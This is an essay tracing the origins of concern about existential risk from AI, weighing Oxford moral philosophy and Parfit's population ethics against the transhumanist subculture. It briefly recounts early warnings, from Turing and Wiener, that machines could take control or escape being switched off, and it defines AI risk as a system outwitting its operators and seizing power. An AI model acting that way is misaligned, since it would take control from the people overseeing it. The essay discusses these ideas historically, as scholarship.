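# Oxford moral philosophy, utilitarianism and the origins of concern about existential risk from AI

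## The question, the terms and the main dates

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction, or some other catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Until about 2000, the people who discussed the idea were mostly novelists, a few scientists and a small circle of technology enthusiasts. The subject now has research institutes, large donors and a technical literature. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critical paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, the idea has also shaped the safety frameworks that the leading AI companies publish.

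People disagree about where concern about existential risk from AI came from. The two familiar answers are that it came from mainstream scientists who warned about machines, or from a 1990s internet subculture whose members wanted to use technology to outgrow human biology. A less familiar answer is that it came from moral philosophers, most of them at Oxford. These were Derek Parfit, who worked on what we owe to people not yet born; Peter Singer, who argued for giving to distant strangers; and the younger philosophers who took up both ideas. They were plainly close to the events, but it is disputed whether they started the worry or picked it up from others and gave new reasons for it.

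Papers from the past year still give incompatible origins for AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces both AI safety and AI ethics to technology ethics, the social study of science, and safety engineering, which studies how industrial plants and machines fail. *Whose Safety?* repeats an argument by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who connect the field to a second wave of eugenics, and treats that origin as a reason why AI safety researchers do not count racial discrimination as a catastrophe.

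The origins of concern about existential risk from AI can help to explain which harms the field notices and which assumptions its members adopted without examining them. They can't show whether the risk is real, because whether a machine escapes control doesn't depend on who first warned about it.

### The two familiar accounts

Accounts that trace concern about AI risk through scientists usually start with the novelist Samuel Butler. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an AI safety institute, wrote a timeline of AI-risk ideas for the blog LessWrong that begins with Butler's 1863 essay "Darwin among the Machines" (Muehlhauser 2012). He found no single inventor of these ideas, which "passed from mind to mind over the course of many decades". Around 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), on a BBC radio discussion programme. He said that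 thinking machines would soon surpass human powers and that at some stage we should expect them to take control, and he credited the idea to Butler.

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines can surpass their designers. His example was programs that played checkers, which could beat the people who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of learning. Machines also work faster than we do, so we may understand what one is doing only after it has finished, when it is too late to switch it off. The instructions therefore need to be right. A bottle factory told to maximise output could bankrupt its owner with unsellable bottles, and a machine that learned war from a war game might win on points at the cost of the country's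 survival. Wiener concluded that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

The third name is I. J. Good, a British mathematician. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. People often quote that proviso as a warning, but the paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good held a research post at Trinity College, Oxford, when he published the paper, according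 to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, but the post alone does not show that his ideas came from Oxford moral philosophy.

Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, present a continuous history from Turing and Good to Bostrom, though they call nearly everything before 2000 extremely speculative. They also note that the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge drew heavily on Good in his 1993 essay on the "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence makes the future unrecognisable.

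Transhumanists read Vinge, which connects him to the other account. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who took part in the movement, told its story in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). Max More and Tom Morrow launched *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on the institute's mailing list. Bostrom remembered Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscience student, and Robin Hanson, later an economist and blogger, among the list's more thoughtful regulars. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) adds Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the best-known person warning of AI catastrophe. In February 1998 Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, told the list about a new World Transhumanist Association. In *Announcement* (1998), he gave its aim as "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline"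 and promised to publicise the risks of new technology as well as the benefits.

### The terms

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from words that people use interchangeably and that mean different things.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom introduced the term in this sense, and Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, call his 2002 wording perhaps the most canonical definition. An asteroid that killed everyone would qualify, as would a collapse from which civilisation never recovered. The Black Death would not qualify, although it killed a large share of Europe's people. AI risk is the part of existential risk that comes from advanced AI, such as a system that outwitted its operators and permanently took power from humanity. A hiring program that turned away qualified women would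 be unjust, but it would not be an AI risk in this sense.

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally. If the same money can cure ten strangers abroad or one neighbour of the same disease, a utilitarian would cure the ten. In that example, the number of people is fixed. Population ethics deals with cases where our choices affect how many people exist, or which people, as when a government decides whether to encourage larger families.

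Two views in population ethics matter for extinction. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, so extra happy lives add value. If one world holds a billion people with a well-being of 9 each and another holds ten billion with 5 each, the totals are 9 billion and 50 billion. The total view therefore ranks the second world higher, although its average person is worse off. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. A couple who decide against having a child, even one who would have been happy, have then made nothing worse, since there is nobody for whom it is worse. The philosopher Jan Narveson, quoted by Beard and Torres, expressed this attitude by saying that utilitarians "are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

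If humanity died out painlessly tomorrow, the loss on a person-affecting view would be about eight billion lives cut short, which is terrible enough. On the total view, the loss also includes every good life that would have followed, perhaps for millions of years, so people alive today would account for only a tiny share of it. Anyone who thinks extinction is far worse than the death of nearly everyone needs something like the total view, or another reason to care whether humanity survives.

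Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, or the top one. A longtermist might fund research on preventing engineered pandemics mainly for the sake of people who will live thousands of years from now. Effective altruism is a movement, begun largely in Oxford around 2009, that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. A member might give to a malaria charity because trials show that it saves more lives per pound than the alternatives. The movement overlaps with utilitarianism but does not require it.

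Transhumanism is the view, as Bostrom (1998) put it in *Transhumanist Declaration*, that "we can and should use technology to overcome our biological limitations". A drug that doubled the healthy human lifespan would be a modest example of such technology. The Extropians were the transhumanist group around More's magazine and mailing list, and Sandberg was a typical member. The rationalists are the online community that grew from 2006 around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. A rationalist asked whether there will be a war next year will tend to give a percentage and revise it as news comes in.

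TESCREAL is Gebru and Torres's acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the hope of bringing about Vinge's singularity), cosmism (roughly, the ambition to spread and remake intelligence across the cosmos), Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. They treat the seven as one bundle, which can put a donor to malaria charities in the same tradition as a 1990s enthusiast for uploading minds into computers. Torres also co-wrote, with Beard, the history that separates a transhumanist wave of research from a later effective altruist one.

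A genealogy is an account of where an idea came from and who passed it on, such as the very short "Butler, then Turing."

These views are distinct, but some people hold more than one of them, so the lineages of the views are harder to separate than they seem. David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, was a utilitarian. Utilitarian ethics was therefore present when organised transhumanism began, before effective altruism existed.

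### The philosophers and the dates

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that distance makes no difference to our duty to help people in need. Derek Parfit (1942–2017) spent his career at All Souls College, Oxford, and founded modern population ethics. Dancy's *Derek Parfit* (2020) places him among the three or four most respected moral philosophers of his time. Nick Bostrom defined existential risk and set up Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to study it. Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, worked there and helped found effective altruism. William MacAskill, a younger Oxford philosopher, founded the charity Giving What We Can with Ord and became the leading public advocate of longtermism.

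Several of the later dates below come from the Future of Humanity Institute's own closing statement.

- 1972: Singer publishes "Famine, Affluence, and Morality".
- 1984: Parfit publishes *Reasons and Persons*, which deals at length with future generations.
- 1988: More and Morrow launch *Extropy* magazine.
- 1998: Bostrom and Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association.
- 2000: Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
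- 2002: Bostrom publishes "Existential Risks", with his definition of the term.
- 2003: Bostrom publishes "Astronomical Waste", on the value of a very large future.
- 2005: Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- 2006: Yudkowsky and Hanson start Overcoming Bias.
- 2009: Ord and MacAskill launch Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, which brings AI risk to a wide public.
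- 2020: Ord publishes *The Precipice*, on existential risk.
- 2024: The Future of Humanity Institute closes on 16 April.

This report follows Burden and colleagues in dating Yudkowsky's institute to 2000. Beard and Torres give 2005, which is wrong and makes the institute look as if it began at the same time as Bostrom's. It began five years earlier, outside any university.

### Four tests for an ancestor

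Singer and Parfit come before the Extropians in this list, and Wiener and Good come before all of them. This order shows little about who influenced later concern about existential risk from AI. Four tests distinguish the people who influenced it from those who only had similar ideas.

1. Priority: which idea came first? This is the easiest test to check and the least informative, because almost every idea has some forerunner.
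2. Contact: has anyone documented that the later thinker read, met or worked with the earlier one? Citations and letters count, and a resemblance does not. The contact also has to come early enough. Bostrom and Sandberg both lodged in Parfit's house, but Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, has Sandberg moving in at the start of 2006, about four years after Bostrom published his definition of existential risk.
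3. Dependence: does the later argument need the earlier one? Take the earlier premise away and see whether the conclusion still follows.
4. Difference: would things have gone differently without it? No archive can answer this outright. The best evidence is whether other people were reaching the same place on their own.

An idea's ancestor can pass the priority test and fail the contact test, as happened with natural selection. In 1831 Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner and fruit farmer, described the principle in the appendix to a book about growing timber for the navy. That was 28 years before Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. When Matthew pointed this out in 1860, Darwin conceded that Matthew had anticipated him but said he had not known of Matthew's views. Most historians believe him, and no one has shown that Matthew's account influenced later work on the theory. The theory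 would probably have emerged without Darwin too, since Alfred Russel Wallace had worked it out independently by 1858.

The history of AI risk may also have precursors like Matthew, and Norbert Wiener is one candidate. A LessWrong contributor, in *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, was struck by how strongly Wiener's passages on war games and the sorcerer's apprentice overlapped with themes from the site. Wiener wrote decades earlier, but the contributor's surprise is weak evidence that at least some people there had not learned those themes from him.

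The historian Quentin Skinner set a stricter standard than these four tests. He held that to claim an influence with confidence, one should show that the later writer knew the earlier work and could not have found the idea elsewhere or arrived at it alone. Hardly any claim about the origins of concern about AI risk would meet that standard. His *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969) also contains a warning that is easier to heed, that researchers' expectations can turn history into a mythology of ideas. The warning is quite relevant here, because the people who trace these origins often have a stake in whether the earlier thinkers look respectable.

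The fear of uncontrollable machines, the concept of existential risk, and the movement that put money and careers behind both could each have different origins, so it must be clear which of the three each test covers.

There are four main positions on the philosophers' place in this history. The first is that Oxford moral philosophy was a separate root of concern about AI. On this view, it supplied the claim that losing the future would be the worst part of extinction, and it would have led to concern about AI independently. The second is that the philosophers were part of the transhumanist subculture and recast its existing project in academic terms. The third is that they belong to mainstream thought about human survival, alongside the scientists who warned about nuclear war and about machines. The fourth is that several traditions with different origins met at Oxford in the 2000s, and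 that their meeting produced the concern about AI that spread from there.

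## The case that moral philosophy is a separate root

People who hold this view trace the concern to Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher at Cambridge, who described the end of human reproduction as the worst crime a utilitarian could imagine. Derek Parfit developed that thought into an argument in 1984, four years before the first issue of the transhumanist magazine *Extropy*. He later taught or influenced the young philosophers who built effective altruism, whose donors went on to fund work on AI risk. On this account, a philosopher could come to see humanity's survival as the great moral question of the age without having heard of transhumanism, as Parfit did at Oxford.

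### A father, a grandfather and some children

David Edmonds, Parfit's biographer, calls Peter Singer the intellectual father of effective altruism and Parfit its grandfather. Singer's argument about our obligations to distant strangers led Toby Ord and William MacAskill to found Giving What We Can. Parfit's influence came largely through *Reasons and Persons*. Edmonds reports a joke among the movement's early members that nobody could work for the charity without owning a copy. Some kept one at home and another at the office. Parfit signed the charity's pledge only in 2014, after pressing the founders to look beyond present poverty.

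*S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, the write-up of an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, contains a stronger version of the claim. Beard, a philosopher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, credits Parfit with a generation of "children" who took up the task of protecting humanity's future. They include Ord, MacAskill, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and Beard. Beard says Parfit was not very practical and trusted other people to use his arguments.

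Ord studied under Parfit at Oxford and calls him his mentor, according to a review of Ord's *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books. Parfit's teaching there also goes back well before effective altruism. Jeff McMahan, now a prominent moral philosopher, arrived at Oxford as a graduate student in 1978. In *Derek Parfit as I Knew Him*, McMahan recalls that his supervisor, Jonathan Glover, passed him on to Parfit because the two men were working on the same questions, including whether we have reasons to cause well-off people to exist. McMahan thinks his thesis may have been the first on what became population ethics.

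Beard's career is also evidence. Beard wrote a doctoral thesis on the part of *Reasons and Persons* about future generations, then noticed that the Future of Humanity Institute was hiring a researcher in population ethics. The opening was a surprise, because philosophers regarded the field as a dead end for new PhDs. The institute evidently valued Parfit's subject enough to fund a post in it.

Beard and McMahan both admire Parfit, and pupils can overrate their teachers. The dates also weaken the case, because the history Beard wrote with Émile Torres puts a transhumanist wave of research before the effective altruist one, and Parfit's "children" mostly belong to the later wave. So there is good evidence that Parfit shaped the people who gave the subject money and academic standing after about 2009, but much less that he shaped those who were already worrying in 2000.

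### From Sidgwick's crime to Narveson's reply

In *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick asked when a person may break a rule that other people ought to keep. His example was celibacy. He wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes from a Utilitarian point of view", yet nobody blames a particular person for staying single, because we can rely on others to have enough children. Sidgwick wasn't worried about extinction at all, and he noted that people thought humanity was, if anything, breeding too much. He used extinction because he needed an example of a disaster that no utilitarian reader would dispute.

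Sidgwick gave his reasons in an earlier chapter. He held that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". Later generations therefore count as much as our own, except that we are less sure how our acts will affect them, or whether they will exist. On population size, economists of Thomas Malthus's school often favoured the number of people that gave the highest average happiness. Sidgwick replied that a utilitarian should multiply the number of people by their average happiness and aim for the largest product. He thought many utilitarians had overlooked this position, known as the total view. He assumed that an average life contains more pleasure than pain, on the evidence that most people act as if death were one of the worst evils.

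Even hostile critics accept this part of the history. Quiggin (2026), in *Utilitarianism*, blames Sidgwick for bringing the total view of population into the utilitarian tradition, and finds it amazingly clear that this is where the tradition went wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* credits Sidgwick with setting the agenda for most of the twentieth century's debates between utilitarians and their critics. In 1973 J. J. C. Smart, a later utilitarian who worked in Australia, asked his readers to compare a universe of one million happy beings with one of two million equally happy beings. He could not help preferring the second, and expected a humane and sympathetic person to feel the same.

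Jan Narveson thought this kind of preference had no basis in utilitarianism. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), he argued that the theory tells us to consider how our acts affect people, and that a child who is never conceived is not a person who misses out. Non-existent people, he wrote, "are not just a special kind of people". On his view, if we can't identify anyone an act would affect, we may do as we like. He continued the theme in two later papers, one of which contains his line about making happy people.

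The economist and philosopher Broome (2005) calls this "the intuition of neutrality". He shares it, and thinks it is our most common intuition about new people. We count the joy a baby brings to its family and the burden it places on others, but we don't usually count the goodness of the baby's own life as a reason for having it. If that is right, Sidgwick was mostly wrong to call it a crime for a generation to choose to have no children. Its members might be lonely in old age, but they would do nothing wrong to the people who never lived.

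Philosophers argued over this throughout the 1970s, and Parfit was not the first to make the opposing case. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, lists Gregory Kavka and R. I. Sikora, both writing in 1978, among those who think preventing extinction is important because of the number of good lives still to come. Kavka's position was not entirely consistent. He compared having children to making promises, and argued that someone who can keep only one promise, and has made it, should not make another. But he also thought that additional happy people add value. *Problems of Population Theory*, an early review of the debate, points out that the comparison then fails, because we have no similar reason to make new promises.

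### Peace, 99% and 100%

Parfit put his own version on the last pages of *Reasons and Persons*. He thought that destroying humanity would be much worse than most people suppose, and asked readers to compare three outcomes:

- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population
- a nuclear war that kills 100%

Everyone agrees that a war that kills 99% of people is worse than peace, and that a war that kills everyone is worse still. Parfit asked which of the two differences is bigger. He guessed that most people would choose the first, but he believed that the second was "very much greater".

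To get there, he needs four premises beyond the ranking itself.

1. The survivors of the 99% war could eventually rebuild.
2. Humanity's future, if nothing cuts it short, would be very long.
3. That future would be good on balance.
4. Its loss makes an outcome worse, even though the people who would have lived in it never exist.

In a world of eight billion people, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill 80 million more. If we count only these deaths, the common answer is correct, because the difference between peace and the 99% war is ninety-nine times as large as the difference between the two wars.

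The calculation can also include people who would have been born later. The New York Review's reviewer gives a million years as the typical lifespan of a mammal species. A steady population of eight billion, living eighty years each, would have 100 million births a year, or 100 trillion over that time. The 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people and, if recovery took a thousand years, prevent up to 100 billion births, for a total loss of up to about 108 billion lives. The 100% war would also kill the 80 million survivors and prevent the remaining 99.9 trillion births, an additional loss more than nine hundred times as large.

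Parfit's conclusion depends heavily on the length of the future. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. The New York Review's reviewer points out that if the risk stayed at that level in every later century, humanity could expect to last only about six more centuries. In that time, 60 billion people would be born. A war that killed 99% of people and took a thousand years to recover from would prevent most of those births. The difference between peace and that war would then be greater than the difference between that war and extinction, which is the reverse of Parfit's ranking. His conclusion therefore holds only if the risk is temporary, or at least falls a long way.

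Parfit came to say something like this himself. In *On What Matters* (2017), he suggested that if humanity survives the next few centuries, our descendants could end the risks by spreading through the galaxy. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argues for a long expected future in another way. He assumes at least a 1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance that it lasts 100 trillion. Multiplying these gives an expected future of at least ten billion years. The result depends on the two 1% figures, and it's hard to see what evidence could establish either.

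The argument also depends on the premise that survivors could rebuild. If 80 million scattered survivors could never restore civilisation, the 99% war would be an existential catastrophe too, and the two wars would differ much less. But philosophers have mostly debated the premise that losing future people matters.

### The non-identity problem

To defend that premise, Parfit had to argue against the person-affecting view. His argument starts with the case of a woman deciding when to have a baby.

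*Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit 2017) gives the last version of the case. Ruth is pregnant, and her child has a disease. The child will live to eighty if she takes a painless treatment and die at forty if she doesn't. Refusing the treatment would be wrong because it would be much worse for the child. Clare has not yet conceived. If she conceives now, her child will have the same disease and die at forty. If she waits two months, she will have a child who lives to eighty. Most of us think she should wait.

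But whom does Clare harm if she doesn't wait? The child she conceives now will have forty years of a life worth living. If she had waited, a different egg and sperm would have met, and a different child would have lived to eighty. We can say that conceiving now is worse for "her child", but only because the phrase can refer to either of two people.

The same thing happens on a larger scale. Since at least 1983 Parfit had used the example of a community that chooses a risky energy policy, which slightly raises its standard of living for two centuries. The policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive, and eventually no one alive would have existed under the safer policy. In the 2017 version, the cheap, risky policy warms the planet, and floods, droughts and heat waves kill many people several centuries later. The policy isn't worse for any of them, since they would never have lived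 without it. On a narrow person-affecting view, nothing has gone wrong. Parfit found this conclusion incredible and rejected the view.

Some philosophers, such as David Boonin, accept part of the implication. Boonin agrees that the risky policy makes things go much worse but denies that choosing it is wrong, and he admits that this is hard to believe. He compares choosing the policy to failing to give money that would save a distant child. Parfit replied that the burden on us is a separate question. If the better choice would burden nobody, he argued, then making things go much worse is surely wrong, whether or not there is a victim.

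Parfit's example of extinction involves no war. In it, we could all live for a thousand years, but only by becoming unable to have children, and everyone chooses to do so. Human history ends when the last of us dies. Nobody is worse off, so a narrow person-affecting view gives us no reason to object. Parfit thought this outcome was likely to be "very much worse" than survival, given what our successors could achieve in a million or a billion years.

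Clare chooses which child to have, and the number of children is the same either way, whereas the choice about human extinction is between a vast number of people and none. Someone can believe that Clare should wait, and that we should choose the cleaner energy policy, while remaining neutral about whether there should be more people. The non-identity problem rules out Narveson's principle in its simplest form, but it doesn't establish that an extra happy life makes the world better.

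### The repugnant conclusion

Sidgwick's total view would establish it immediately, and Parfit would not accept the total view. His reason is what he called the repugnant conclusion.

In one of his examples, a million people live at a well-being level of 1,000, for a total of one billion. In another possible world, a hundred billion people live at level 1, with lives barely worth living, for a total of a hundred billion. The total view ranks the second world higher. For any population of flourishing people, it must rank some larger population with lives barely worth living higher.

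This result is surprisingly hard to avoid, even without starting from the total view. If a world has a billion people at level 10, adding another billion at level 6 seems to improve it, provided the added people have lives worth living and do no harm to the first group. Moving everyone to level 8.5 then seems better again, because it raises the total from 16 billion to 17 billion and removes the inequality. By these judgments, two billion people at 8.5 are better than one billion at 10. Repeating the two steps often enough leads to a huge population with lives barely worth living. Beard says of the various ways to escape this conclusion that "they're all terrible".

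In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) tested the view that only average welfare matters by comparing two hells. In one, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years. In the other, ten million people suffer equally great agony for one day less. On the average view, the hell with ten people is worse, which nobody should believe.

He then tried a compromise in which the quality of people's lives always matters and the quantity of good life also matters, but only up to a ceiling in any one period. This would have supported the argument about extinction even if the total view were false. Because the ceiling applies to each period separately, each new century of good lives would add value, and humanity's end would be a tremendous loss.

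The compromise also breaks down. It puts no ceiling on suffering, since one more person in agony is always just as bad. Imagine an enormous population across many planets, with wonderful lives for all except one person in every ten billion, whose life is not worth living. If all these people live in the same century, the good reaches its ceiling while the suffering keeps adding up, and the result is very bad, but if the same lives are spread over many centuries, with ten billion in each, the result is very good. Parfit called this the absurd conclusion and wrote that he could not believe it. *Reasons and Persons* ends without the theory he was looking for, which he called Theory X.

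Parfit was still looking when he died. He had submitted the paper about Clare, marked as unfinished, the day before, on 1 January 2017. In it he proposed that an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. The drab world of a hundred billion people has a hundred times the total benefit of the flourishing world of a million, but a thousandth of the benefit to each person. Parfit judged the drab world worse overall. He did not say how to weigh total benefit against benefit to each person in closer cases, such as some number of people at level 100 against twice as many at level 75.

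Beard and Kaczmarek argue in *On Theory X and What Matters Most* that Parfit's late papers together contain everything Theory X requires. Other philosophers have tried to prove that no theory can meet those requirements, and Parfit admitted that his principle might still feature in more complicated arguments for the repugnant conclusion. He seems never to have had a worked-out theory that implied extinction would be bad.

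### How far this is utilitarianism

Sidgwick and Smart were utilitarians. Parfit is harder to classify, which matters for this history because people often describe the whole tradition as utilitarian.

In the last chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit expected two groups to agree with him about the three outcomes. Utilitarians would agree because extinction, which Sidgwick had called the greatest of crimes, would prevent so much possible happiness. The second group thinks the mere sum of happiness has little value. They care about what Sidgwick had called "ideal goods", which were the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world community. They would agree because extinction would prevent the greatest achievements, which still lie ahead. So the argument doesn't depend on utilitarianism, as long as the future contains something worth having.

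Parfit also separated the goodness of outcomes from the rightness of acts, which a utilitarian does not do. He imagined a choice between giving Jack, who is seventy and about to die, one more year of life and making the next person to exist someone who lives twenty years longer than the person who would otherwise exist. He thought that the second outcome would be better, but that we might still be right to save Jack. He kept only the general outlook of utilitarianism. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal*, quotes Parfit's summary of the book, that our reasons for acting should become more impersonal.

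In the third volume of *On What Matters*, Parfit concluded that what matters most now is "how we respond to various risks to the survival of humanity". He also called on rich people to transfer at least a tenth of what they inherit or earn to the poorest. He added that our survival matters even more if we are the only rational beings in the universe.

This states the priority clearly, but it appeared in 2017, when Bostrom's institute had been in Oxford for twelve years. Parfit's last paper warns against ignoring "existential risks", which is Bostrom's term. We therefore can't tell from Parfit's late work who influenced whom.

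### The objections

Melinda Roberts (2025) restates the person-affecting case in a form that avoids many of Parfit's criticisms. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* challenges McMahan, who believes that extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes. It uses Glover's example of a pill that makes people better off but infertile. If everybody takes it, the wellbeing of the people now alive rises from, say, level 8 to level 10, but humanity ends. If many refuse it, a great many future people will live at level 10. McMahan thinks that everybody taking the pill would make things worse. Since everyone alive would gain from it, the explanation has to lie with the people who would never exist.

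Roberts agrees with him that merely possible people matter for their own sakes and that a happy life benefits the person who has it. But she argues that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers the loss exists in that outcome. A miserable child's suffering therefore counts against the world where the child exists, but the happiness a child misses by never being conceived doesn't count against the world without that child. On this view, other things equal, extinction is neither better nor worse than survival.

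This is a serious reply, and it differs from the view Parfit attacked when he complained that philosophers treat harms as intrinsic and benefits as comparative. Roberts treats both as real and asks where the loss falls. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) defends a similar asymmetry, on which we have strong reason not to create miserable lives and no reason to create a life just because it would be happy. But the child Clare conceives now could not have had a longer life, and nobody else is worse off, so on Roberts's condition as she states it, Clare's choice can't make things worse. That gives people who are sure that Clare should wait a reason to reject the condition, though those who are surer that they have no duty to populate the galaxy may prefer to keep it.

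Contractualists object for a different reason. On T. M. Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it could reasonably be rejected by somebody, and people who never exist can't reject anything. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns concludes that extinction is wrong only because of the pain, early deaths and psychological trauma it causes people who do exist, so a painless extinction that everyone chose would wrong nobody.

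In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) answer Finneron-Burns and Frick with an idea from Parfit's last paper, that coming into existence can be good for a person without being better for that person than never existing. Future people could therefore have a claim on us, though not necessarily as strong a claim as existing people have. According to Hear This Idea, many people consider the distinction between "good for" and "better for" to be "linguistic trickery". Even if it is sound, it allows contractualists to recognise such claims but does not require them to. Parfit's simpler answer was that contractualism does not cover the whole of morality. In his view, we should avoid giving people reasons to complain, but we can also do good by giving them reasons to be grateful.

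A third group doubts that extinction would be bad. Mogensen cites David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if there were no more people, and Paul Taylor, who wrote in 1981 that the rest of the living world would probably greet our departure with a hearty "Good riddance!" Todd May has argued that our treatment of animals should make us take this doubt seriously. Sidgwick had already acknowledged that his remark about the greatest crime assumed that human happiness ranks above that of other animals.

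Häyry (2024), in *The Unthinkable Conclusion*, tries to reach a similar conclusion starting from Parfit's work. The argument is that every family line will eventually produce somebody whose life is not worth living, and that if we may not sacrifice that person for the benefit of the others, nobody should have children. Häyry is clear that Parfit did not hold either premise. The argument depends mostly on the premise about sacrifice, which someone who thinks that many good lives can outweigh a few terrible ones will reject.

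Parfit himself took pessimism seriously. In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he asked whether human history would be worth it, and said that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Mogensen remarks that "might" is much weaker than "will". Parfit's best reply to the pessimists is that the bleak view was fairly plausible in earlier centuries, and that our successors would be able to prevent most human suffering. Population ethics can't settle whether they would choose to, which is a question about politics and psychology.

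Other philosophers agree that we should prevent extinction, but for different reasons. Some hold that humanity is valuable in itself and worth conserving, apart from the welfare of future people. *Why prevent human extinction* (2024) objects that this additional value would inevitably bring conflicts of its own. Handfield thinks that the main reasons for continuing the species are partial and will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually reverse and favour ending it.

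The New York Review reviewer worries more about how much the future could require of us than about whether it counts. With a one-in-six risk in every century, humanity can expect six more centuries. Halving the risk permanently gives twelve, a gain of six. Halving it again gives twenty-four, a gain of twelve. Each reduction makes the next sacrifice more worthwhile, and the reviewer fears that we would become "moral slaves" to the future. Parfit's distinction between outcomes and acts offers some protection, since he did not think we must always do what would make things go best, but nobody has said exactly where the limit on our obligations lies.

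### The missing machines

AI does not appear in any of these arguments. Sidgwick wrote about celibacy, Smart about imaginary universes and Narveson about births. In 1984 Parfit wrote about nuclear war, which had worried him since he was a student, and a reader who wanted to act on the last chapter of *Reasons and Persons* in 1985 would have campaigned for disarmament. His premises would have been the same if he had written about an asteroid, because his argument is about how much we would lose if humanity ended and does not address what might end it.

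Parfit's later interest in effective altruism did not lead him to worry about AI either. Edmonds, describing Parfit's plea for giving to the problems of the future, lists meteors, nuclear war, bioterrorism, pandemics and climate change as the dangers, but not AI. If Oxford moral philosophy was a separate root of concern about AI, the idea that a machine could cause a catastrophe still had to come from elsewhere.

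## The case that the lineage belongs to the transhumanist subculture

In the early 1990s the Extropians were already arguing about superintelligent machines, while the philosophers working on Parfit's problems were arguing about population size. An account that begins with the transhumanists can explain where the interest in such machines came from, which the Oxford account cannot. In the strongest version of this account, a small group of people met online because they wanted to live much longer, think much faster and settle space. By the early 2000s they had worked out what they hoped for and feared from superintelligent AI. Oxford then gave them a university affiliation and the vocabulary of moral philosophy, and effective altruism brought them donors.

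### The Trojan horse

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student in development policy at the University of Antwerp, makes this argument most bluntly in *Effective Altruism* (2023), where she calls effective altruism a Trojan horse for transhumanism. Newcomers hear about malaria nets and deworming pills, while those who stay are taught that the best way to help the most people is to secure the far future, largely by making AI safe. Gleiberman thinks this second message was the purpose from the start.

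She first compares the goals that Extropians published in 1988 and 2003 with the projects that the FTX Future Fund, which was financed by a cryptocurrency fortune, promoted in 2022. She finds that the core had hardly changed: space colonisation, superintelligent AI, human enhancement, digital minds, and even prediction markets and charter cities. There is a documented link in at least one case, since Robin Hanson set out his proposal for prediction markets in *Extropy* in the early 1990s and later shared a blog with Yudkowsky. But the comparison is a little unfair. The Future Fund existed to support long-term causes, so it was the part of effective altruism most likely to match the Extropians' goals, whereas the movement's global health grants would have matched very few of them.

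The second step is the rebranding of the late 1990s. The Extropians were libertarians, often openly hostile to government, and this embarrassed transhumanists who wanted academics to take them seriously. Bostrom, Pearce and the sociologist James Hughes built new organisations at a distance from the Extropians. Gleiberman has strong evidence for this in a 2002 strategy paper, in which Hughes advised transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and to accept that governments should make the new technologies safe and share them fairly. Hughes expected this to win them public and political support.

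Hughes's paper shows that at least one leading transhumanist thought about safety partly as a matter of presentation. It doesn't show that the concern began that way. In 1998, four years earlier, Bostrom had promised to publicise the risks of new technology when he announced the new association.

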